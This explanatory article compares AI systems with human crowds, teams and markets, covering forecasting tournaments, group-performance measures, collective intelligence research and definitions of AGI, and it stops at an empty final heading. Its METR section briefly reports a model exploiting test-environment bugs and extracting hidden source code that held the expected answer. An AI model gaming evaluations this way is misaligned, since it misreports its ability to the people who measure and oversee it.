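# Comparing AI capabilities with those of human groups, organisations and markets

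## What is compared when an AI is set against a group

Researchers usually compare an AI's score with that of one person. A smaller and newer body of work compares AI with a collective, meaning any set of people whose separate outputs go into one result, such as a crowd of strangers, a project team, a company, a market or a whole scientific field. The AI is nearly always a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text until it can answer questions, write code or argue a case. Testers give the model a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and compare its score with a human baseline, the score that people reached on the same tasks. A collective has several possible baselines, and the model can score above one and below another.

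An AI can do better than the average person on a test but worse than the best person or a crowd. The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test measures how well people read emotions, using 36 photographs of the area around a person's eyes, each with four words to choose from. In *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025) gave the test to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now well out of date, in 100 separate runs, and compared the results with the published answers of 17,680 people. GPT-4o averaged 90 per cent and the average person 71 per cent. The best people got every item right, which no run of GPT-4o did. The researchers also formed crowds of 5 to 90 people or GPT-4o runs and had each crowd vote. They estimated that crowds of people were 99.8 per cent accurate and crowds of GPT-4o runs 95.9 per cent.

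Both human wins are slightly weaker evidence than they seem. The best score among 17,680 people is bound to reflect some luck, and GPT-4o was still ahead at the 97th percentile of each side, 94 per cent to 91. The answer key may have favoured the crowd, since a photographed expression has no correct label apart from what people see in it, and a vote among people will therefore tend to reproduce the key.

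The remaining comparison, in forecasting, ended in a draw. Metaculus, a website where people put probabilities on future events, ran a tournament in spring 2026 with 173 forecasting bots and ten Pro Forecasters, people it had picked for their record. On the 99 questions that both sides answered, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. Yet when Metaculus combined the ten best bots into one forecast and the ten Pros into another, the bots trailed by only 1.25 points a question, and the 95 per cent confidence interval, −4.87 to 2.37, includes zero. The top bot alone trailed the combined Pros by 4.51. Combining probably helped the bots more because they had worked apart, while the Pros could read each other's forecasts as they worked and so already had much of what combining would add. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that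 in September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time.

### What counts as "the AI"

A forecasting bot is a language model plus a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, prompts or memory, or runs several cooperating copies of it. A model that uses tools to take actions over many steps towards a goal is an agent. A bot's results depend a good deal on its scaffold. Metaculus entered 65 bots of its own, all with the same prompt of about 30 lines and usually one internet search, and reports that the best of them, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, came 18th. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several research processes in parallel, took screenshots of the web pages that would settle a question and combined the results of multiple runs. *FutureEval*, the Metaculus programme that includes the tournament, therefore scores bare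 models on a fixed prompt separately from the bots that developers enter.

According to Hindustan Times, the best forecasting systems combine models from different firms and have them investigate different parts of a question and debate the answer. Comparing such a system with a human group means comparing two groups.

### Five kinds of collective

Human collectives differ in how their members communicate, how they split up the work and how many contributions become one result.

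| Collective | Communication | Division of work | How results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | Little or none | Everyone does the same task | Someone outside takes an average, a median or a vote |
| Team | Direct, everyone with everyone | Members agree on it and change it as they go | Discussion, until there is one answer or product |
| Organisation | Reports, meetings and files, along set channels | By job and department | Managers and procedures pass partial work along and decide |
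| Market | Mostly through prices | Each trader chooses what to study | Trades move a price |
| Research community | Papers, talks and letters | Each laboratory picks its own problems | Peer review, replication and slow acceptance |

Real groups can mix these types. The Metaculus Pros could comment on each other's forecasts, as a team would, but a formula produced their joint answer, as in a crowd. Some mixtures do better than the pure form. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) build on the finding that averaging the consensus answers of small discussion groups is more accurate than averaging the answers of people who never spoke. They tried the same procedure on language models, in tasks ranging from visual estimation to sports forecasting. Deliberation helped groups of different models but not groups of clones of one model.

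### What groups add and what they cost

The simplest advantage of a group is that its members can work in parallel. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, AI Impacts' survey of evidence on how groups outperform individuals, gives the example of ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one. Members can also specialise, which is how a hospital treats illnesses that no single doctor on its staff could treat. They also catch each other's mistakes. AI Impacts describes a 1932 experiment in which groups of four solved puzzles far more often than individuals did. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and most were rejected by someone other than the person who proposed them.

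The best-known advantage of a group is that it pools information, an effect called the "wisdom of crowds". Individual estimates miss in different directions, so much of the error cancels in the average. Averaging does not remove correlated errors, which are mistakes that members of a group tend to make together. A crowd made from one model usually has this problem. In the emotion test of Akben and colleagues, the accuracy of human crowds rose steeply with their size, while extra runs of GPT-4o added almost nothing.

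Groups also have disadvantages. Their output seldom rises in proportion to headcount because members have to coordinate. In a 1952 study of twenty-questions games that AI Impacts cites, groups of four did no better than pairs. Psychologists call the gap between what the members' abilities would allow and what the group achieves process loss. Groups are also slow. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes clients who wait weeks for a panel of human forecasters. Finally, members want different things. A reader commenting under the AI Impacts article, who objects to calling corporations superintelligences, points out that a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive or reverses some other mistake. Many people had seen the mistake for years, but none of them could profit from correcting it.

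### Five choices in every comparison

Comparing an AI with a group requires choosing the group, the task, the resources, the aggregation rule and the outcome. Each choice can change the conclusion.

How an AI compares with a human group depends on which group is chosen. In an overview of its forecasting research, Metaculus places bots above the general public, level with active forecasters and below the best ones. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) notes that some writers call a crowd wise if it beats its average member and others only if it beats its best members. The size of the group can also change the result. Akben and colleagues used a second emotion test, with colour photographs of a more diverse set of faces, and the coefficients they report for it imply that human and GPT-4o crowds are equally accurate at about eight members, with the GPT-4o vote more accurate below that number and the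 human vote more accurate above it.

The same choice arises for the AI systems. Metaculus picked its team of ten bots by their results on questions that the Pros never saw, so luck on the shared questions could not affect the selection. A joint forecast from all 173 bots would have been clearly worse.

The choice of tasks needs as much care. Of the 99 shared questions, 63 were yes-or-no, 27 were numerical and 9 were multiple choice. The bot team trailed by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.47 on numerical ones. Metaculus warns against reading much into such small samples. Still, a tournament with more numerical questions might have had a different winner.

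Fairness is hardest to define when allocating resources. Metaculus gave the Pros three days for each question and let them talk in the comments. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts, but their slot fell at the end of the three days, when the news was freshest. Equal time would not make the comparison fair, because a model reads much faster than a person. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that a model does in half an hour the research that would take him a week. Equal budgets would favour the AI even more. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for an AI forecast that arrived in five minutes, and estimates that a human panel would cost tens of thousands of dollars. No allocation is neutral, so a score means little unless the testers state what resources each side had.

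The aggregation rule turns individual answers into one group answer. Metaculus took the median for yes-or-no questions and averaged the forecasters' whole probability distributions for numerical ones. Free-text answers take more steps to combine. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined diagnoses that physicians and five language models had given for more than 2,000 written cases. They first mapped every diagnosis to a code in a standard medical vocabulary, so that two names for one disease would count as the same vote. They then gave the diagnosis in place *r* on each list 1/*r* points, weighted by how accurate that kind of source had been on other cases. The union score, the share of tasks that at least one member solved, is a much more generous rule because it gives the group credit even if nobody in it could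 have said which member was right.

That leaves the outcome, the quantity on which somebody wins. For a question that resolves yes, the Metaculus head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability),

so a mean of −1.25 says that the bots typically put about 1.2 per cent less probability, in relative terms, on what actually happened. That is close to nothing. But the Pros had the better forecast on 64 per cent of the questions, and the average came out near level because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If one counts wins instead of points, the Pros' lead looks real: a fair coin would favour one side that strongly less than one time in a hundred. The medical study has a similar split. All five models together clearly beat each single model at getting the right diagnosis somewhere in the top five, which is what a doctor looking for ideas would want,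 but only equalled the best model at putting it first.

### The objection that human intelligence is social to begin with

Some scholars think that comparing AI with individual people is a mistake, whatever the baseline. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, an essay by a linguist and a biologist first published in The Conversation, argue that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. No scientist works alone, because discovery depends on shared methods, peer review and institutions, and people developed language together over thousands of years. On their view, a machine that does better than one person on an exam has therefore surpassed only a fragment of human intelligence. They call the comparison a category error. Halpin (2025), in *Artificial intelligence versus collective intelligence*, traces the mistake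 to the field's origins, arguing that AI research adopted the self-contained individual of Locke and Kant as its model of the mind and that even work on neural networks kept it.

This criticism of benchmarks with individual baselines is right, and it is a good reason to test AI against groups. But the essay also claims that AI systems do not cooperate and that they process information in isolation. That no longer describes systems in which several models split up a question and argue over it, and Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found that such exchanges can make the models more accurate. A forecasting score cannot show whether the models share meaning or responsibility as colleagues do.

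One could also reply that a language model is a product of collective work, since it learned from what a very large number of people wrote. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger anticipate this and answer that the written record is narrow. About 80 per cent of online content is in ten of the more than 7,000 languages that people speak. Their answer matters for local knowledge and for ways of life that left little text, but less for a task such as diagnosing a written case, where the relevant knowledge is mostly in print. The person in the human baseline is also no more isolated from collective work than the model is. A doctor who takes a test alone draws on medical school, textbooks and the habits of her profession, but she cannot ask a colleague during the test.

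The better argument for human variety is that physicians are sometimes right when a model is wrong. Zöller and colleagues tested five models, all now several generations old, and four were more accurate than the average physician. Yet when a model left the right diagnosis off its list, an individual physician still named it in 30 to 38 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

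## How the performance of human groups is measured

A medical panel can include a doctor who knows the right diagnosis and still give the wrong one, because her colleagues outvote her or because she never speaks up. This is a case of process loss, which the psychologist Ivan Steiner defined in a short equation:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss.

Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, named four things that determine what a group accomplishes: the task and the members' relevant resources, motivation and coordination. The task and resources set the group's potential, and weak motivation and poor coordination make the group fall short of it.

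Researchers can observe a group's actual productivity, but they have to calculate its potential productivity from how the members perform alone and a rule for how the task combines their efforts. They subtract the actual from the potential and count the difference as process loss, so any error in the calculated potential carries over into the process loss. When a group does better than its calculated potential, psychologists call the difference a process gain.

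### How the task combines people's efforts

Steiner classified tasks by how they combine members' efforts. In an additive task, such as a tug-of-war, the efforts add up. In a disjunctive task, one member who solves the problem is enough, because the group can submit that person's answer. In a conjunctive task, every member has to succeed, so the group can do no better than its weakest member. The same group's potential performance therefore varies widely with the type of task.

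| Task type | Example | What sets the potential | Potential if members score 2, 4 and 9 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Tug-of-war | The sum of all members | 15 |
| Disjunctive | A maths problem with one right answer | The best member | 9 |
| Conjunctive | Climbing a mountain on one rope | The weakest member | 2 |

Steiner described two further types of task. In a compensatory task, the group averages its members' judgements, so one person's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. In a discretionary task, the members decide for themselves how to combine their work, as a band does, and a researcher can calculate the group's potential only after learning what they decided.

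The University of Oregon's lecture notes on Steiner's scheme, *Task performance*, add two qualifications. A group with a disjunctive task matches its best member only if it recognises who that is. A group with a conjunctive task can avoid being limited by its weakest member if the work is divisible, because it can then give each person a part that suits them.

Whole organisations can have the conjunctive problem too. The National Academies' *Organizational Linkages* (1994) gives the example of a car factory whose body shop becomes more productive. The factory may not produce more cars unless the other operations in the sequence also speed up.

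Groups can outperform individuals at one task but not at a similar one. In a 1938 study by Thorndike that AI Impacts summarises, groups did better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. A likely reason is that when one member solves a clue, the whole group has the answer, and the others can check that it fits. Someone making a crossword has to choose each word with all the other words in mind, which makes the work hard to divide.

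### Does talking help a group solve problems?

Groups usually solve more puzzles than individuals do, but this does not show that the members helped each other. Four people working separately would also solve more than one person if somebody collected their answers and kept any that was right. The Lorge–Solomon baseline gives the size of this improvement.

Suppose that each person working alone solves a given puzzle with probability *p*, and so fails with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* people work separately and their failures are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

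1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 4, this is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. A real group of four that solves 60 per cent of such puzzles does twice as well as its average member but has a process loss of 16 percentage points. About 2.6 people working separately would also reach 60 per cent. If the task were conjunctive, so that all four had to succeed, the potential would be 0.3⁴, or less than 1 per cent.

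The baseline is the expected union score of *n* people working separately, which counts a problem as solved if any of them solves it. Testers apply the same measure to AI benchmarks. The score does not require anyone to recognise the right answer, so it is a fair standard for puzzles whose answers are obvious once found, but too strict for a hard diagnosis, where a group may not recognise the right answer even when one member proposes it.

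The formula also goes wrong when puzzles differ in difficulty. Suppose that each person has a 0.6 probability of solving any puzzle in one half of the set and cannot solve any in the other half. Their average is still 0.3, but four people working separately would be expected to solve only 49 per cent of the set between them, because none of them can solve the harder half. A group that solves 60 per cent then shows a process gain instead of a process loss. Using an average *p* in the formula always makes the baseline too high when difficulty varies, so researchers should calculate the baseline puzzle by puzzle.

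The groups' higher success rate in Shaw's 1932 puzzle experiment, described in the previous section, does not show that discussion helped. The formula implies that at least one of four people working separately would also have succeeded more often than one person alone. The way members caught each other's mistakes is better evidence that discussion helped, because a person working alone has nobody else to do this.

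Patrick Laughlin's letters-to-numbers experiments used a stricter comparison, between groups and the best individuals. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) describes two problems in which ten letters stood for ten numbers in an unknown order. Individuals and groups of two to five people tried to crack the code in as few trials as possible. On each trial, they proposed an equation in letters and received the answer in letters, then proposed a hypothesis about the code and learned whether it was right. If A + B comes back as CD, for example, C must be 1, because two different digits add up to 17 at most.

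The groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals. This process gain is convincing because the best of five scores usually includes some good luck, which makes it hard to beat. The groups also proposed more complex equations, which can reveal more of the code in a single trial. Pairs did worse than the larger groups. Scientific American reports that pairs only matched two people working separately, and that groups of four or five did no better than groups of three.

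However, the experiment counted trials rather than working time. If each trial takes equally long, a trio that needs half as many trials as one person still uses more hours of labour. Using a trio therefore saves money when each trial is an expensive laboratory test, but not when wages are the main cost.

### How much a crowd gains from averaging

Estimates need a different measure, because an estimate is rarely simply right or wrong. The usual measure is the squared error, the square of the distance between an estimate and the truth. For any set of estimates, the following holds exactly:

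squared error of the crowd's average = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates.

The variance is the average squared difference between the estimates and their mean. The identity follows from splitting each member's error into two parts, the difference between the estimate and the crowd's mean and the difference between that mean and the truth. Squaring the sum of these parts gives their two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero over the members because the estimates' differences from their mean add up to zero.

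Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 125. Their mean guess is 105, which is off by 5, while the best individual guess is off by 10. The crowd's squared error is therefore 25. The individual squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The guesses differ from the mean by −25, 5 and 20, and the squares of these differences average 350. This matches the identity, since 25 = 375 − 350.

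If the first person guesses 120 instead of 80, that guess is just as far from the truth, so the average squared error is still 375. But all three people now guess too high, so the variance of their guesses falls to about 39 and the crowd misses by 18, which is worse than its best member. The crowd did well at first only because its members' errors were in different directions and partly cancelled out.

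So under squared error, an average is never worse than the average member, but it may or may not be better than the best one. The identity also covers probability forecasts, which researchers often evaluate with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions. The Brier score of an averaged forecast is the members' average Brier score minus the variance of their forecasts. The identity does not hold for a median or a vote.

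Disagreement helps a crowd when its members disagree because they know different things. Someone who guesses at random usually adds more to the average error than to the variance, which makes the crowd's estimate worse.

### How many independent opinions a crowd contains

Group members who have read the same news or learned the same method tend to err in the same direction. The correlation of their errors, *r*, measures how strong this tendency is over many questions. It is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they all make the same mistakes.

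To see what correlation costs, suppose that each of *n* members has errors with variance *v* around zero and that each pair of members has correlation *r*. The error of their average then has variance (*v* ÷ *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). The average of *m* fully independent members would have an error with variance *v* ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent members:

*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

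A hundred members whose errors correlate at 0.6 count as 100 ÷ 60.4, or about 1.7 independent ones.

| Correlation of errors | 10 members count as | 100 members count as | 1,000 members count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

A crowd's effective size cannot exceed 1 ÷ *r*, where *r* is the correlation between its members' errors. At a correlation of 0.1 the limit is ten people, and a crowd of a hundred has nearly reached it. Beyond that point, finding members who think differently is far more useful than finding more members. AI Impacts cites a 1924 study by Gordon in which people estimated an object's weight, and the averages of larger groups were more accurate than those of smaller ones. This is the expected result if people judge the weight separately and share no strong error. The same formula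 applies to several language models, or to several runs of one model, once someone has measured how strongly their errors correlate.

### The collective intelligence factor

Each of these measures describes how a group does on one kind of task. If a group also had a general ability, a single test could predict how it would do on most other tasks. Anita Woolley of Carnegie Mellon University, writing for the OECD, explains that researchers studying teams typically asked what makes a team good at a particular task, whereas research on collective intelligence is about groups whose tasks vary.

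This research is modelled on the intelligence test. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, a statistical method that condenses many correlated scores into a few underlying ones, summarises this pattern as a single general factor, *g*. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) looked for a similar factor in groups and called it *c*. Its two studies randomly assigned 699 people to groups of two to five.

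In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made a joint moral judgement, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together. Each group then played checkers against a computer. The groups' scores on the first five tasks had an average correlation of 0.28, and the first factor explained 43 per cent of the variance, against 18 per cent for the next. In the second study, which had 152 groups and a wider range of tasks, the first factor explained 44 per cent. In tests of individual intelligence, the first factor typically explains between 30 and 50 per cent.

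The 43 per cent and the correlation of 0.28 express nearly the same fact, although the 43 per cent sounds more impressive. If five tasks have nothing in common, each factor explains 20 per cent of the variance, and chance will push the first a little higher. If every pair of tasks correlates at 0.28, the first factor explains (1 + 4 × 0.28) ÷ 5, or 42 per cent. For a typical pair of tasks, a group's score on one accounts for only about 8 per cent (0.28 squared) of the variance in the other.

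The members' own intelligence seemed to matter little, and this finding attracted the most attention. In the first study, *c* correlated with the checkers result at 0.52, while the members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.18, which was not statistically significant. In the second study, the final task was an architectural design problem. Among 63 people who did it alone, the more intelligent ones did better, but in groups the members' average intelligence was again not a significant predictor. Groups tended to have a higher *c* when their members scored well on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (the photograph test from the previous section) and when a few people did not dominate the conversation. Groups with a high *c* also had more women, largely because the women scored higher on the photograph test. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*.

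### Objections to the factor

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six samples and concluded that the general factor explains little of the variance in many of the tasks. The original data from Woolley's first study also suggest this. A group's *c* correlated at 0.86 with its score on the visual puzzles but at only 0.38 with its brainstorming score, although both scores went into calculating *c*. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, calculated the average share of a task's variance that the factor explains, leaving out what is specific to the task. The share was 31 per cent for Woolley's first study and 22 per cent for the second, while some statisticians want at least 50 per cent. Rowe and colleagues point out, however, that an ordinary intelligence test with four parts reached only 30 per cent in one of their samples, so anyone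 who rejects *c* on this ground may have to reject *g* as well.

Credé and Howardson also suspect that some groups did not try. Hunt (2017), in *We need to reconsider how we work as a team*, reports Credé's example of a brainstorming task that gave each team ten minutes to think of uses for a brick. Teams got a point for every use, however impractical, yet at least one team scored zero. If a few teams make no effort on anything, they come last on every task, which makes scores correlate across tasks for reasons unrelated to ability. Credé adds that teams can perform consistently across tasks even if their members hardly interact, since a team's score can be just the average of what each member did alone.

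Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that the data do not support the claim that effort and members' abilities inflated the correlations, though they agreed that the measures need improving. Part of this disagreement depends on what the score is for. A manager choosing between two teams would want to know if one of them never tries, but a researcher studying what groups are capable of should exclude teams that make no effort, such as one that lists no uses for a brick, especially before comparing the groups with an AI.

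A third objection is that the general factor exists but reflects the intelligence of the individual members. Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, tested Woolley's model in three studies with 312 people. Individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and for practically all of them in a statistical model that combined two of the studies. According to a forum summary of the paper, the disagreement is partly due to method, because the earlier work used ordinary regression, while Bates and Gupta used a model that separates a group's general ability from what is specific to each task. The choice of tasks probably mattered too. Several of Bates and Gupta's tasks, such as filling in missing letters, were close to ordinary IQ test questions, which one clever member can often solve for the whole group. In Steiner's terms, these tasks are nearly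 disjunctive.

### Does the factor predict anything?

The most useful evidence comes from tasks that were not part of the test. Rowe and colleagues combined eight samples with 857 groups and found that *c* correlated with later performance at 0.26 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40), half the figure from the checkers game. The correlation for members' average IQ was lower, at 0.06, but this estimate uses only 366 groups. Earlier reviews, which covered a much wider literature on teams, found a correlation of 0.28 between average IQ and group performance, about the same as the new figure for *c*. Whether *c* predicts performance better than IQ therefore depends heavily on which studies one includes.

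The results also differed by who ran the study. Of the 19 samples that Rowe and colleagues found, seven came from researchers with no connection to Woolley. Every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least in part. The independent attempts failed in quite different ways. Bates and Gupta found a strong first factor but identified it with IQ, whereas Barlow and Dennis, who used three tasks and online groups, found no valid general factor. Most studies were also too small to detect the correlations they were designed to test.

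*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a larger analysis from the same year, pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for a general factor and reported that this factor predicts performance on tasks outside the test. How a group collaborated was the best predictor of its *c*, followed by its members' individual skill and then the group's composition. This weakens the view that *c* is only IQ under another name. However, the analysis is not an independent confirmation, because two of the original researchers, Woolley and Thomas Malone, also worked on it.

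Proponents of the factor have since given it more structure. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025), a preprint that also pools 22 studies with 1,356 groups, favours a hierarchical model with three factors, for collective memory, attention and reasoning. A review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues found that a single factor applies only to well-structured tasks such as logical puzzles. Performance on planning, creative work and tasks with conflicting motives had several dimensions, according to the summary in *High-performing teams*.

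### Whether a group should get a single score

A correlation of 0.26 is too weak to justify one. If somebody tests two groups and gives both a new task, the group with the higher *c* will do better about 58 per cent of the time, assuming the scores follow a bell curve, compared with 50 per cent for a group chosen by coin toss. Most groups in these studies were also made up of students or paid volunteers who did contrived tasks for an hour or two. Credé objects that people in real organisations know each other, have different skills and often have a leader. AI Impacts describes a 2015 study of lie detection in which groups that had worked together before did better than newly formed ones, so a score from a first meeting may soon be out of date.

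Rowe and colleagues recall that in the early 1980s personnel psychologists thought a test that was valid for one job could be useless for the same job in another firm. Larger analyses showed that this view rested on flawed methods and that general intelligence predicts performance in most jobs. If independent teams run large enough studies of groups, they may still find that a general collective intelligence predicts how groups perform.

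For now, it is safer to score a group separately on each kind of task and to report how its members score alone. Similarly, if a model beat all 40 of Woolley's trios at visual puzzles, one could conclude very little about how it would compare with them at brainstorming, because even among the trios the two scores correlated at only 0.30.

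## Definitions of advanced AI that use groups as the standard

An AI can beat every individual at a task and still do worse than a group, so a definition of very advanced AI needs a standard beyond the individual. The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed one in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and defines it on a sliding scale rather than by a single threshold. A system is a *t*-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts given time *t* for the task.

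| Time the experts have | What the AI would have to do better than most of them |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognise objects in pictures, tell whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text, look up a fact |
| 1 hour | Sit an exam, diagnose a patient, write a short article |
| 1 day | Review a scientific paper, negotiate a business deal |
| 1 month | Found a startup, write a new operating system |
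| 1 year | Basically everything |

In 2023 Ngo judged that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs. He stops at a year because he thinks longer projects can almost always be broken into parts that people can complete without an overview of the whole. One commenter objects that learning surgery or higher mathematics from scratch takes longer than a year. This matters little for existing professions if the AI learned them in training, but people would still have work to do if it could not learn a new one.

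Ngo extends the scale to groups. A (*t*,*n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people working together on a task for time *t*. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outdo what all of humanity could achieve on a task in a year.

The extension also sets a higher standard, because a (*t*,*n*)-AGI has to beat any group of *n* people, while a *t*-AGI only has to beat most experts. Even with *n* = 1, a (*t*,*n*)-AGI would have to beat the best person in the world.

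### What (*t*,*n*)-AGI leaves open

Ngo sets aside how much computing power the AI uses. He expects that an AI able to do a task at all will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computers. This is plausible for a single proof or diagnosis, but not for tasks that are hard mainly because there is so much to do. If everyone on Earth spent a working year of 2,000 hours transcribing old archives, they would put in 16 trillion hours. An AI that transcribed a hundred times as fast as a person would need 80 million copies to do the same work in that time. An AI far cleverer than any human could therefore fail to be a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI because there were too few chips to run it.

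Ngo explains in the comments that the AI also gets unlimited time, while the people get a fixed amount. An AI that needed ten years to beat a team's one year of work would therefore qualify, though hardly any customer would choose it over the team.

The definition also doesn't specify how the *n* people are organised. For a group of ten, "any group" presumably includes the ten best people with the best possible division of labour, and a tester would have to find them. With 8 billion people there is only one possible group, but nobody knows how to organise it. What humanity actually achieves in a year is a low standard for most tasks, because hardly anyone works on them, and nobody can calculate what humanity could achieve without process loss.

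How much a larger *n* raises the standard also depends on the type of task, as in Steiner's scheme. The standard rises very little for choosing a chess move, because a thousand players together are not much better than the best of them, but it rises a great deal for engineering. An AI could match a million people at one task and lose to a team of five at another, so it makes more sense to give *t* and *n* for each kind of task than one pair for the whole system.

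A commenter on Ngo's post also objects that the time limit doesn't count preparation. The physicist Ed Witten can answer some questions about string theory in one second because he has thought about the subject for decades. The commenter spent a month or two working out how a new type of lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, would behave, and afterwards could immediately list the consequences of a design change. Ngo replies that a fair test would cover the whole month of research, and that asking only about what one expert has been studying is cherry-picking. This answer works for an individual project but is harder to apply to an established team, whose members may have spent years learning to work together before the test begins.

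### Ranking AI against skilled individuals

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposed a scale called Levels of AGI that compares AI systems with individual people rather than groups. Above Level 1, which is roughly the performance of an unskilled person, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so only people fluent in English count when the task is writing English. Level 2 starts at the 50th percentile of these adults, Level 3 at the 90th and Level 4 at the 99th. A Level 5 system outperforms all humans. A system that reaches a level on most cognitive tasks counts as general at that level, and Morris and colleagues call a general Level 5 system artificial superintelligence.

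Morris and colleagues evidently use "100 per cent of humans" to mean each person rather than all people together. They put AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at Level 5 in its narrow field because it does better than the world's top scientists. A system could therefore meet their definition of superintelligence and still treat patients less well than a hospital does. Their table of levels lists one human collective, Amazon Mechanical Turk, as an example of Level 0, "No AI". Mechanical Turk is a website where crowds do small tasks for pay.

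Percentiles of individuals are much easier to measure than percentiles of groups. A few hundred skilled adults are enough for a rough estimate of the 99th percentile. The same estimate for teams of ten would require ten times as many people, and the result would depend on how the teams were formed.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, also compares AI with individuals, but like Ngo it measures difficulty in time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the agent would complete with a 50 per cent chance of success. The horizon does not measure how long the agent itself works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

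METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. METR then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the agent's 50 per cent horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, whatever the value of *b*.

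*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes and found that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, although Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon Marcus gives as 16 hours in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

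To estimate an agent's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the newest models still failed few tasks. Cheating also made the measurement harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

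METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

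Marcus objects that 50 per cent is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview's 80 per cent horizon as four hours. With *h* = 16, that makes *b* equal to 1, and the curve then implies a horizon of about 50 minutes at 95 per cent success and about 10 minutes at 99 per cent. These last two figures are rough extrapolations, since METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure a 99 per cent horizon accurately, but they show that "a 16-hour model" is a poor description of what one could safely delegate.

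METR also compares AI with people who know little about the project. It likens its testers to new hires or freelancers, and someone who has worked on the same software for years would often be much faster. Naam calculates that at an 80 per cent success rate, AI handles tasks of only about nine minutes in Google's own work and 16 minutes in OpenAI's.

### What a "six-month task" means

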